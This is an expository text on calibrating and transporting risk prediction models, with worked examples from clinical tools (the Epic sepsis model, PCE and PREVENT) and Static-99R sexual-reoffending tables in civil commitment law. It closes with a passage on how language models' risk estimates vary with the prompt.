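PROBAST+AI separates a model's quality from its *applicability*, which depends on who wants to use it. A developer may have chosen patients well for one purpose, but the model may still not suit the assessor's hospital. A good result in one place therefore doesn't show that a model will work everywhere, and Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

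A model's published results are often unreliable even for the population it was developed on. Riley and colleagues cite a review that rated 545 of 606 covid-19 prognosis models at high risk of bias.

### Correcting for a different base rate

The simplest recalibration needs only the local base rate and the base rate where the model was built:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of the outcome ÷ development odds)

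Suppose a model built where 20% of patients have the outcome gives someone a 40% forecast, and the new hospital's rate is 5%.

1. The old odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667.
2. The local odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and the development odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Their ratio is 0.21.
3. The new odds are 0.667 × 0.21, or 0.14, which is a probability of about 12%.

The original 40% combined base-rate odds of 0.25 with evidence about the patient that multiplied those odds by 2.67. The formula keeps the 2.67 and replaces the 0.25.

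It therefore assumes that the mix of ages, test results and other predictors among people with the outcome is the same in both places, and likewise among people without it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives two situations where this can hold. A disease may become more or less common but present in the same way, or developers may have added extra sick patients to the training data to balance it.

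*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* fitted models on one dataset and applied them to another. Adjusting for the local rate of dengue improved the fit in 20 of 28 transfers.

EchoNext-Mini is an AI model that checks electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for several heart conditions. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied it to 45,878 patients from another medical centre. Its average predicted probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40.4%, but only 5.1% of patients had it.

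The move was not the main cause, because the average forecast was also far too high in the model's own test data, at 34.3% against an actual rate of 5.3%. The researchers corrected the forecasts with a version of the formula that in effect assumes half the model's training patients had each condition. At a true rate of 5%, this turns a forecast of 40% into about 3%. The correction used no local outcomes and largely fixed the averages. It could not change how well the model ranked patients, a measure called discrimination, which for aortic stenosis had fallen from 0.86 in the model's own test data to 0.78 after the move.

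### How the base-rate correction fails

Base rates can differ because the patients differ in ways the model already takes into account. Suppose a clinic that sees only patients under 60 adopts the two-factor forecaster. Its stroke rate is 10% instead of 20%, so the formula multiplies the odds by 0.44 and cuts a smoker's forecast from 15% to about 7%. But the rate among smokers under 60 is still 15%. The forecaster already uses age, so the formula counts it twice.

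The clinic can avoid this error by comparing its stroke rate with the average uncorrected forecast for its own patients. Both are 10%, so the forecasts need no correction. The clinic can also check discrimination, which must be the same in both places if the formula's assumption holds, according to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025). The two-factor forecaster's discrimination is 0.70 in the full clinic and 0.64 among patients under 60, so the assumption fails, though equal discrimination would not have proved that it held.

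A calibration plot of observed rates against forecasts can also reveal the failure. Well-calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If only the base rate has changed, the uncorrected forecasts all lie on one side of the diagonal, and the formula moves them onto it. If the predictors carry weaker evidence in the new place, the corrected points form a line flatter than the diagonal. For example, the outcome might occur in 8% of patients with a corrected forecast of 12% and in 2% of those with a corrected forecast of 1%. In the clinic for under-60s, all the corrected points would lie above the diagonal, because the correction made every forecast too low.

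The formula would have made a heart-disease model's forecasts worse in Innsbruck, Austria. Van Calster and colleagues describe how researchers built the model on 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had a significantly narrowed heart artery. The rate among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck was 44%, so the formula would raise a forecast of 40% to 54%. But the model's forecasts there were already too high, with odds about 2.8 times too large on average. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, where 1 is ideal.

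The same signs can also be weaker evidence in general practice than in hospital. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* cites a model for blood clots in the leg that was built on hospital patients. In general practice, it missed a larger share of the people with clots and wrongly flagged a larger share of those without. A likely reason is that doctors refer the clearer cases to hospital, so the signs are less useful for telling who has a clot among patients not yet referred.

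### Correcting the slope, or starting again

With enough local outcomes, a hospital can estimate the correction directly instead of assuming that only the base rate has changed:

log of new odds = *a* + *b* × log of old odds

If *b* stays at 1, the hospital estimates only *a*, the intercept, and every patient's odds change by the same factor. Estimating *b*, the slope, as well corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious. For example, a slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 replaces the odds with their square root. This would correct the earlier forecaster's probabilities of 10% and 90% to the observed rates of 25% and 75%.

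*Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, on stroke patients, recommends changing the intercept when the outcome's frequency seems to differ in the new setting, and the slope too when the original model may have been overfitted. Overfitting is likely if the model was developed on little data, and *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that changing only the intercept will then typically not be enough.

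The third option is to refit the model by estimating the weight of every predictor again from local patients. Refitting can change how the model ranks patients, so it can recover discrimination lost in the move. Changing the intercept or applying a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged. In Innsbruck, refitting improved calibration.

Each step needs more local data than the one before.

- **Base rate or intercept.** If 20 of 400 local patients have the outcome, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%. The corrected version of a 40% forecast could then be anything from 7% to 17%. With 100 outcomes among 2,000 patients, the range narrows to 10–14%.
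- **Slope.** In the invented clinic, an estimate of the slope from 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have strokes, would typically be off by about 0.12. With 200 patients it would be off by about 0.28, so the clinic could not reliably distinguish a slope of 0.7 from 1.
- **Refitting.** The hospital needs roughly as much data as someone building a new model, and the 500 patients in the earlier heart-attack example were too few for stable forecasts.

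*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* supports starting with the smaller corrections. Any regular updating improved performance over leaving the model unchanged. Refitting never did better than adjusting the intercept or slope, and it often needed substantially more data to do as well. That result may not hold for a model whose predictors have changed their meaning, because adjusting the intercept or slope cannot fix that problem. A hospital should test the corrected forecasts on patients whose outcomes it did not use to make the correction.

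### A sepsis model in four health systems

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent tests covering 922,754 cases and found discrimination of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

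Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using forecasts made after the model went live. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers found the cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

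| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, but the same score still meant different things from one hospital system to another. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Base rates do not explain the variation, because Michigan and Oregon have similar rates of sepsis but very different cut-offs. Both are large academic hospitals that take complicated cases, so Michigan could not have relied on results from a similar institution. These differences remained even though all four systems had already tuned the model on local records.

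The results also leave out some of the patients the model is meant for. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care when no blood count was available, and so excluded patients who developed sepsis then. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that wants early warning for everyone should count them as cases the model could not help with.

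### American heart-risk equations in newer patients

American doctors have used the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke when deciding whether to offer a statin. The equations come from older studies, mostly of Black and White Americans. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a successor called PREVENT, which uses more recent and varied data and leaves out race.

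*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 193,885 members of a California health plan. The patients were aged 40 to 75 in 2013, had no diabetes or previous heart disease, and had not taken statins in the past two years. The researchers followed them for ten years and recorded who later filled a statin prescription.

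| Patients, by forecast | Average forecast | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, 7.5% to under 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| PCE, 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% to under 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| PREVENT, 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Across all patients in these groups, the PCE forecasts were about twice the observed rates, while PREVENT's were close to them. Discrimination was almost identical, at 0.725 for the PCE and 0.723 for PREVENT, so comparing how well the equations ranked patients would not have shown the difference. The overestimate was not limited to one health plan. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the equations in 298,276 patients and found that the PCE overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group.

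Newer equations can still be inaccurate in another region. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested the older PCE and newer PREVENT equations in China. Among 63,845 men, there were about 35% fewer heart attacks and strokes than PCE predicted and about 29% more than PREVENT predicted.

*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* notes that, within the United States, other researchers found PREVENT's risk estimates too low for Black patients, veterans and poorer people. It suggests that part of the error comes from how PREVENT accounts for people who die of something else first. The equations put all such deaths in one category, although the shares due to cancer, overdoses and injuries differ between populations. If this explanation is right, standard recalibration will not remove the error.

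### When treatment changes the outcomes

In the Californian data, PREVENT is well calibrated overall but underestimates risk for people who never took a statin. The first result concerns *risk under usual care*, the chance of the outcome given the treatment that similar patients typically go on to receive. The second concerns *risk without treatment*, the chance of the outcome if the patient does not take the drug. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs the risk without treatment.

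A model that doctors act on will tend to look wrong when someone checks it against outcomes under usual care. Suppose the invented clinic adopts the two-factor forecaster and gives its drug to everyone with a forecast of 20% or more, meaning everyone over 60, and that the drug halves the risk of a stroke.

| Patients | Forecast | Stroke rate without the drug | Stroke rate once the clinic acts on the forecasts |
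|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers under 60 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Smokers under 60 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Non-smokers over 60 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Smokers over 60 | 35% | 35% | 17.5% |

The clinic now sees 125 strokes instead of the 200 the forecasts implied, and discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.60. An evaluator who saw only these outcomes would conclude that the forecaster exaggerates the risk of older patients. If the clinic then recalibrated the forecasts to match these outcomes, no patient's forecast would reach 20%, so the clinic would stop giving the drug. Among the next 1,000 patients, those over 60 would have 150 strokes instead of 75.

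An evaluator can test forecasts of risk under usual care on all current patients, whatever treatment they receive. These forecasts suit a hospital planning beds or budgets, but they go out of date when treatment changes. Testing forecasts of risk without treatment requires untreated people, and every source of them has a weakness.

- People in the untreated arm of a randomised trial are comparable with those in the treated arm, but volunteers for trials may differ from ordinary patients.
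- Records from before the drug existed cover ordinary patients, but the outcome may have become rarer since for other reasons.
- Today's untreated patients are recent, but doctors and patients had reasons for not using the drug, and those reasons may affect the outcome.

Lee and colleagues used the last kind of comparison. They conclude that the PCE estimates a patient's risk without a statin more accurately than PREVENT does, and that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people undertreated. The direction is plausible, but the effect is probably smaller than their table suggests. Among people with a PREVENT risk of 7.5% to 10%, the event rate was 13.5% without a statin and 6.1% with one. That is a 55% reduction, compared with one-third in the Mayo Clinic's statin decision aid, even though only 11% of the statin group had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up.

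The way the study sorted patients may explain part of the gap. It counted people as statin users only if they filled a prescription before any heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill one beforehand, and so usually counted as a non-user. This raises the observed rate among non-users and makes PREVENT look less accurate than it is.

Sepsis alerts can instead raise the observed rate of sepsis. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which is some reassurance. But the hospitals had already been using the older model's alerts, so the earlier rate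 was also subject to this effect.

Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, similarly distinguish models that predict risk under the care patients actually receive from models that compare how one patient would do on different treatments. Only the second kind can guide the choice of a drug, and validated evidence for that use is lacking for the heart-rhythm drugs they reviewed.

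### Checking again

Van Calster and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor a model in each place that uses it, because referral patterns and treatments change. In fertility clinics, for example, doctors began transferring fewer embryos and freezing more of them, which can change how often a treatment cycle leads to a birth.

Monitoring is slow when forecasts cover many years. Suppose the invented clinic takes in 1,000 similar patients each year and forecasts 200 strokes within ten years for each intake. Chance could move the count by up to about 24 either way. If the true rate fell by 4% with each intake, as Pate and colleagues found for heart disease in England, the fourth intake after the model's launch would have about 170 strokes, few enough to show that the forecasts were too high. But the clinic would not have the full count until ten years after those patients arrived, which is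 14 years after the launch.

The clinic could get an answer sooner by counting only strokes in the first year after arrival. But each intake would have only about 20 of these, and a fall to 17 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The clinic could get larger numbers by pooling its records with those of other clinics, if it first checked that their patients and treatments were similar enough to its own.

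## Choosing the comparison group in court: sexual reoffending scores

A hospital can check a model's forecasts against its own patients' outcomes and then correct the forecasts. Courts can rarely do this with forecasts of crime, partly because no one can see whether a detained man would have reoffended if free. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) reports that by 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia had *civil commitment* laws, which let courts detain some men after their prison sentences for sexual offences end. Expert witnesses in these cases often rely on Static-99R, a checklist whose scores come with printed reoffending rates.

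### Ten items and a printed rate

Karl Hanson in Canada and David Thornton in England created Static-99 by merging two earlier checklists, according to Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016). An evaluator can score the revised version, Static-99R, from official records without interviewing the man being assessed.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35, 0 if 35–39, −1 if 40–59, −3 if 60 or over |
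| Never lived with a partner for two years | 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sexual offence | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sexual offences | 0 to 3 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Conviction for a sexual offence without contact | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
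| Any male victim | 1 |

Suppose a 30-year-old man with no earlier convictions has never lived with a partner and has assaulted a woman he did not know. He scores 4. A 45-year-old man with the same history scores 2, and a 60-year-old scores 0.

The evaluator then looks up the score in the tables in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021). In the main table, 9.2% of men with a score of 4 reoffend within five years, compared with 4.6% of those with a score of 2 and 2.2% of those with a score of 0. These rates come from a *norm group*, the samples of men whose scores and later criminal records researchers used to make the table. Reoffending means a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence, although about half of the samples recorded only convictions.

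The "R" in Static-99R refers to the revised age item. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) showed, with data on 8,390 men from 24 samples, that the original scale overestimated reoffending by older men. New age weights improved the ranking of the men only slightly but made the predicted rates much more accurate for older men. The original Static-99 therefore ranked people about as well as its replacement but was badly calibrated for that group.

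### From one table to four, and then two

The first norms came from three Canadian samples and one British one, made up largely of men released in the 1970s. When researchers collected newer samples, they found that men with the same score reoffended at very different rates from sample to sample. The developers replaced the original norms with several new sets and told evaluators to use professional judgement to choose the set that best matched the man being assessed.

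Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010), in *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, show what this meant for an invented 62-year-old with three sets of convictions for violent sexual offences, who is awaiting a commitment trial. Static-99R then had four norm groups, and his single score gave these rates:

| Norm group | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Routine samples, which roughly represent everyone in a prison or probation system | 8.7% | none given |
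| Men whom officials had selected for treatment | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| All selected samples together | 15.4% | 22.6% |
| Men whom officials had selected as high risk | 20.1% | 29.6% |

Sreenivasan and colleagues asked whether he was more like the men in the routine samples or the high-risk samples, and found no empirical way to decide. He was in a forensic hospital, had completed its treatment programme, and was older than most men in any of the samples. Other critics of the scale, Abbott and Franklin, called the instructions for choosing any group except the routine one confusing and speculative.

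The developers later dropped two of the four groups, leaving only the routine and high-risk tables. In *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (2016), Hanson, Thornton and colleagues compared 8,805 men in 21 studies. They found strong evidence that men in the high-risk samples reoffended more often than men in routine samples, but little evidence that men selected for treatment formed a distinct group.

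Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* reports that Lee and Hanson updated the routine rates in 2021 with more American data. The five-year rate fell from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2, and from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6. Lee and Hanson thought these changes too small to affect most decisions, because the choice of norm group matters more. In the high-risk table, the rate for a score of 2 is 11.3%.

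The workbook's current rates are as follows. The 20-year figures are projections from the shorter follow-ups.

| Score | Routine, 5 years | High-risk, 5 years | Routine, 20 years | High-risk, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
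| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% | none given | none given |

The two tables converge at high scores. Lee and Hanson concluded that the choice of table makes relatively little difference from a score of 6 upwards, but their own update weakens that conclusion because it lowered the routine rates and left the high-risk rates unchanged. The gap at a score of 6 grew from about 5 percentage points to 8.

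### Why the ranking is stable and the rates are not

Lee and Hanson fitted a curve to each of 12 routine samples, estimating the reoffending rate at the median score of 2 and how much the odds of reoffending rise with each extra point. The rise per point varied between samples no more than chance would explain, but the rate at a score of 2 varied significantly.

In the combined routine table, each point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45. Suppose that in one state 4.6% of men who score 2 reoffend, as do 17.6% of men who score 6. If every man's odds are twice as high in another state, the rates there are about 9% and 30%. In both states, the odds for a man who scores 6 are more than four times those for a man who scores 2, so the scores rank the men in the same order. But an evaluator who used the first state's rates in the second would greatly underestimate every man's risk.

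The high-risk table starts higher, but each point multiplies the odds by only about 1.28, so the tables meet at a score of about 10. The tables probably converge because officials who picked out a low-scoring man as high risk usually knew something bad about him that the checklist leaves out. A man who scores 10 would look dangerous to anyone who read his record, so being picked out adds little information about him.

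Helmus reports that obvious differences between samples, such as the year of release, the type of offence and whether researchers counted charges or only convictions, explained little of the variation in rates. Most likely, the samples differed in risk factors that can change over time and that Static-99R omits. Men who share a score of 2 are therefore not a homogeneous class in Salmon's sense, and the mix of such men varies between samples.

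### Who chooses the table, and how

The workbook recommends the routine table for most men. Before using the high-risk table, an evaluator should measure the missing risk factors with a second scale, such as the STABLE-2007. Men in routine samples average about 7 on the STABLE-2007, so a score of 6 is no reason to leave the routine table.

Helmus also advises evaluators to use more than one scale, to report probabilities with humility, and never to adjust a scale's result by professional judgement. A study of 441 people released from Minnesota prisons supports the last point. Scores on a scale called MnSOST-3 were strongly related to later arrests for sexual offences. A committee that included a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist then set risk levels using the scale and anything else it thought relevant, and those levels had little or no relationship to later arrests.

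Choosing the high-risk table because a man seems dangerous is much like making such an adjustment, since it more than doubles the rate for a score of 2 without changing the score. Evaluators also seem to choose differently depending on who hires them. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 109 experts who assess men for civil commitment. Experts who usually worked for the defence preferred the routine table and five-year rates, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred the high-risk table and ten-year rates. The preferences of experts employed by state agencies were closer to those of the prosecution's experts, but state experts were more likely than the others to find the choice of norm group difficult.

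With the current tables, these preferences would lead one side's expert to report a 12.8% risk for a man who scores 5, and the other side's expert to report 32.1%. Both would be reading a published table accurately. Experts have less room to differ in the scoring itself. Helmus cites a study in which Static-99R scores favoured the side that hired the expert much less than scores on a more subjective psychopathy checklist did.

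Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* notes that lawyers may choose experts who already hold convenient views, so the survey does not show that being hired changes an expert's opinion. Either way, a court hears the same two numbers, and it can reasonably ask each expert which table they used in their last ten cases and why.

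A newer method, published by the Association for the Treatment and Prevention of Sexual Abuse, adds the missing risk factors to the formula, so the evaluator no longer has to decide which of two groups a man resembles. The formula starts from a five-year reoffending rate of 7.5% for men with the median scores, 2 on Static-99R and 7 on STABLE-2007. Each Static-99R point adds 0.215 to the log odds, and each STABLE-2007 point adds 0.0677. A man who scores 2 and 14 gets about 11.5%, close to the high-risk table's 11.3%, but the figure comes from his own measured risk factors.

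The method still needs a base rate. Its 7.5% comes from one Canadian sample in which researchers collected reoffending data with unusual care, while the routine table gives 4.6% for a score of 2. *How to Combine the Static-99R With the SAPROF-SO* (2026) considers a further addition, a scale of protective factors relevant to reoffending.

### Testing the tables on other men

Evaluators can check which table fits by comparing each table's rates with the outcomes of a new group. Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, did this for Swedish men who had committed sexual offences in the 1990s and undergone a court-ordered psychiatric investigation. The developers had built the high-risk norms partly for such men. Of the 100 men the researchers could follow for five years, 11 reoffended.

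| | Routine table | High-risk table |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of reoffenders | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| Expected number divided by observed number | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| 95% interval for that ratio | 0.87 to 2.35 | 1.18 to 2.84 |
| Brier score | 0.092 | 0.096 |

The routine table fits better. Chance could easily explain the difference between 15.8 and 11, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the difference between 20.2 and 11. However, the study is small, and the tables have nearly the same Brier scores. Giving every man the observed rate of 11% would have scored 0.098. The researchers also had to leave out 29 men for lack of data. All 29 had been sentenced to psychiatric care, so the sample under-represents the men most like those the high-risk table is meant for. A Swiss study that Baudin and colleagues cite also supports using the routine table when no large, recent local sample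 exists.

American studies suggest that even the routine rates may be too high. Helmus describes studies of 1,626 men in California and 17,455 men released from prison in Texas. In both, the men reoffended about half as often as the routine norms of the time predicted. In a Minnesota study of about 500 men, the rate was less than half of that predicted, although the follow-up was a year shorter. Lee and Hanson's update closed only part of that gap. It lowered the rate for a score of 2 from 5.6% to 4.6%, while half of the earlier rate would be 2.8%.

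Incomplete records may account for some of the difference. If a man on parole commits a sexual offence and the authorities simply send him back to prison, his record may show only a parole violation. Men who have been deported cannot appear in later American records at all. Lee and Hanson note that Latino men seemed to reoffend less than the norms predicted, but that the difference largely disappeared once researchers excluded deported men.

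A state with enough data could make its own table. Hanson and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 men, including 100 reoffenders. Texas far exceeds both minimums, since about 4% of the 17,455 Texans, or roughly 700 men, were arrested again for a sexual offence within five years. A Texan table would fit Texan records better than an international one, but it would also leave out whatever those records miss.

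### "More likely than not"

Most commitment laws require a finding that the man is likely to reoffend, and some are more specific. Washington State requires that he be "more likely than not" to reoffend, which means a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most severe restrictions on liberty depends most heavily on absolute probabilities, the least reliable information these scales provide.

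No score up to 10 reaches a 50% risk within five years in either table. Over 20 years, which the workbook treats as close to a lifetime, the risk first passes 50% at a score of 8 in the routine table and 7 in the high-risk table. A man who scores 7 has a 20-year risk of 40.2% in the routine table and 51.1% in the high-risk table, so the choice of table decides which side of the legal threshold he falls on. Few men are in this position, since only about 4% of men in the Canadian samples that the workbook uses for percentiles scored 7 or more.

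The tables also count a different outcome from the one in the law. Washington's law concerns "predatory acts of sexual violence", whether or not the police ever find out about them, while the tables count charges and convictions for any sexual offence. The mismatch pushes the estimate in both directions:

- **Undetected offences** make the printed rates too low. Helmus cites a 2019 model in which a recorded rate of 15% after five years could correspond to a true rate anywhere between 19% and 82%, depending on assumptions about reporting and prosecution. She thinks that the true gap is probably smaller than the model's authors fear, since someone who offends repeatedly is likely to be caught eventually.
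- **Less serious offences** make the rates too high. In an Austrian sample, the five-year rate fell from 6% to 4% when researchers counted only offences that involved contact.

Helmus concludes that the printed rate is a plausible middle estimate and that moving more than 10 points away from it needs a strong justification. This is sensible advice for most scores, but it cannot settle a case near the threshold, because ten points either side of 40.2% runs from about 30% to just over 50%. An expert can honestly report that range and explain that a figure such as 50.3% for a score of 8 is too imprecise to show that the man is above the threshold.

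### The margin of error for one man

A separate dispute is whether a group's rate can be used for one man at all. In 2007 the forensic researchers Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated margins of error for the original Static-99. Of 129 men with a score of 6 or more, 52% had reoffended within 15 years, and the usual 95% interval for that group's rate is 43% to 60%. They put the 52% into the same formula with the number of men set to one, and got an interval of 6% to 95%. They concluded that the margins for individuals were wide enough to make the results "virtually meaningless".

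The same calculation would give the clinic's smoker under 60, whose risk is 15%, an interval of about 1% to 85%, whether the clinic had counted 250 such patients or 250 million. The formula measures how far an observed rate may be from the true rate, given the number of people observed. Setting that number to one discards the other 128 men and treats the remaining man as having an observed reoffending rate of 52%, which is impossible because the observed rate for one man can only be 0% or 100%.

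Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which the player loses if the dealer turns over a diamond. We know from the deck that the player's chance of winning is exactly 75%, but their formula gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. The 75% already expresses the uncertainty about whether the player will win.

After other researchers objected, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, acknowledged problems with the calculation but argued that they had no better option, because the scales' developers had not used methods, such as logistic regression, that allow a proper calculation. Hart later used logistic regression on 90 men, 16 of whom had reoffended, and again found wide intervals. Those intervals were valid, but they were wide because the sample was small, as with the heart-attack model built on 500 patients. With thousands of men, the intervals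 for each score are narrow.

Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that an interval meant to cover one man's outcome is uninformative by definition. He either reoffends or does not, so the interval must include both 0 and 1 whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that sorted men perfectly into two groups, with reoffending rates of 94% and 6%. Such a test would transform the courts' work, yet men in both groups would have the same interval. They proposed reporting the interval for the group the man most resembles and judging separately how well that group represents him.

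Imrey and Dawid reviewed the argument as statisticians in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) and found it seriously mistaken. They are right about the calculation. On Dawid's view of individual risk, there is also no unknown true value for a wide interval to contain.

Hart, Michie and Cooke were nevertheless right that a group's narrow interval does not apply to each of its members. Hanson and Howard made the same point with two machines whose coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, respectively. Someone who tosses 10,000 coins from the mixed output will get heads about 50% of the time, give or take one point, although no coin has a 50% chance of heads.

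For a score of 2, the routine Static-99R table gives an interval of 4.0% to 5.2%, while the high-risk table gives 8.6% to 14.6%. The two intervals do not overlap. Each accounts for chance in its own samples, but neither accounts for the possibility that the man belongs with the other group. Dawid quotes a typical report from another tool, which puts a person's likelihood of violence between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%. A judge could easily take that range to cover all the uncertainty about the person, but it can only describe the rate among people with similar characteristics.

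An expert can avoid the confusion by describing the group first. For a score of 2, the report could state that between 4.0% and 5.2% of men with that score in routine samples were charged or convicted again within five years, compared with between 8.6% and 14.6% in high-risk samples. It could then explain why the expert thinks one group is the better comparison. An expert who relies on experience instead of the scale has the same problem, because they are also comparing the man with a group, and nobody else can inspect that group.

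### The European rule on predicting crime

The EU has restricted some forecasts of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

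The ban probably doesn't cover Static-99R as evaluators normally use it. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it defines profiling as automated processing of personal data. A psychologist who adds up ten items and reads a rate from a table uses no such system and does no automated processing. The position would change if a company trained a model on the same criminal records and sold software that calculated each man's probability of reoffending. A court or prison service that acted on that probability alone would risk breaking the ban, particularly if the model used facts such as age and relationship history.

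If the probability is only one part of a wider assessment, the ban is unlikely to apply. The Act instead lists reoffending risk tools used by police and other law-enforcement bodies as high-risk if they do not rely solely on profiling. It sets requirements for their data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

The word "solely" gives institutions a reason to add human judgement, which can catch facts that no checklist contains, such as a man's stated plan to reoffend or a severe disability. But the Minnesota committee added human judgement, and its risk levels predicted reoffending far less well than the scale did. To comply without losing accuracy, an institution could have staff check the facts behind the score, justify the choice of norm group in writing, and record any other concerns separately, without changing the printed rate.

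## Estimates from language models and forecasts about AI deployments

An expert witness who reports a man's Static-99R rate can name the table it came from and the samples of men behind the table. If a lawyer pastes the same man's record into a language model and asks for his chance of reoffending, the model returns a number without a table. That number depends on the facts the lawyer chose to paste and on an unrecorded base rate that came from patterns in the model's training text.

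### The prompt as the information base

Each of the clinic's four forecasters uses a fixed list of facts, but a language model accepts any text, so its information base changes with every prompt. In Höltgen's terms, the prompt is the simplified description of the case and the model is the rule that turns it into a number. For example, "a smoker aged 52" and "a smoker aged 52 who runs marathons" can describe the same patient but lead the model to estimate different risks.

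A prompt may also leave out the population. The clinic found its 15% for smokers under 60 by counting, but a model that has never seen the clinic's records can only use what its training text contained about smokers in general. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, an early large test, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) began each prompt by stating that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018. They point out that one set of scores can't in general be calibrated to several populations at once. An ordinary statistical model needs no statement of the population, because the data used to build it define one.

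Facts that should make no difference can also change a model's estimate. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 relevant facts, and asked four models to score their risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour and whether the patient likes chocolate. Under all four prompt styles, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point as more of these facts were added. The extra facts made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores under most styles, but asking for a formal, logical assessment changed them a lot. Nobody can tell which scores were right, because the patients were invented. The prompts also told the models to exclude baseline risk, so the scores were not probabilities that a hospital could compare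 with its admission rate.

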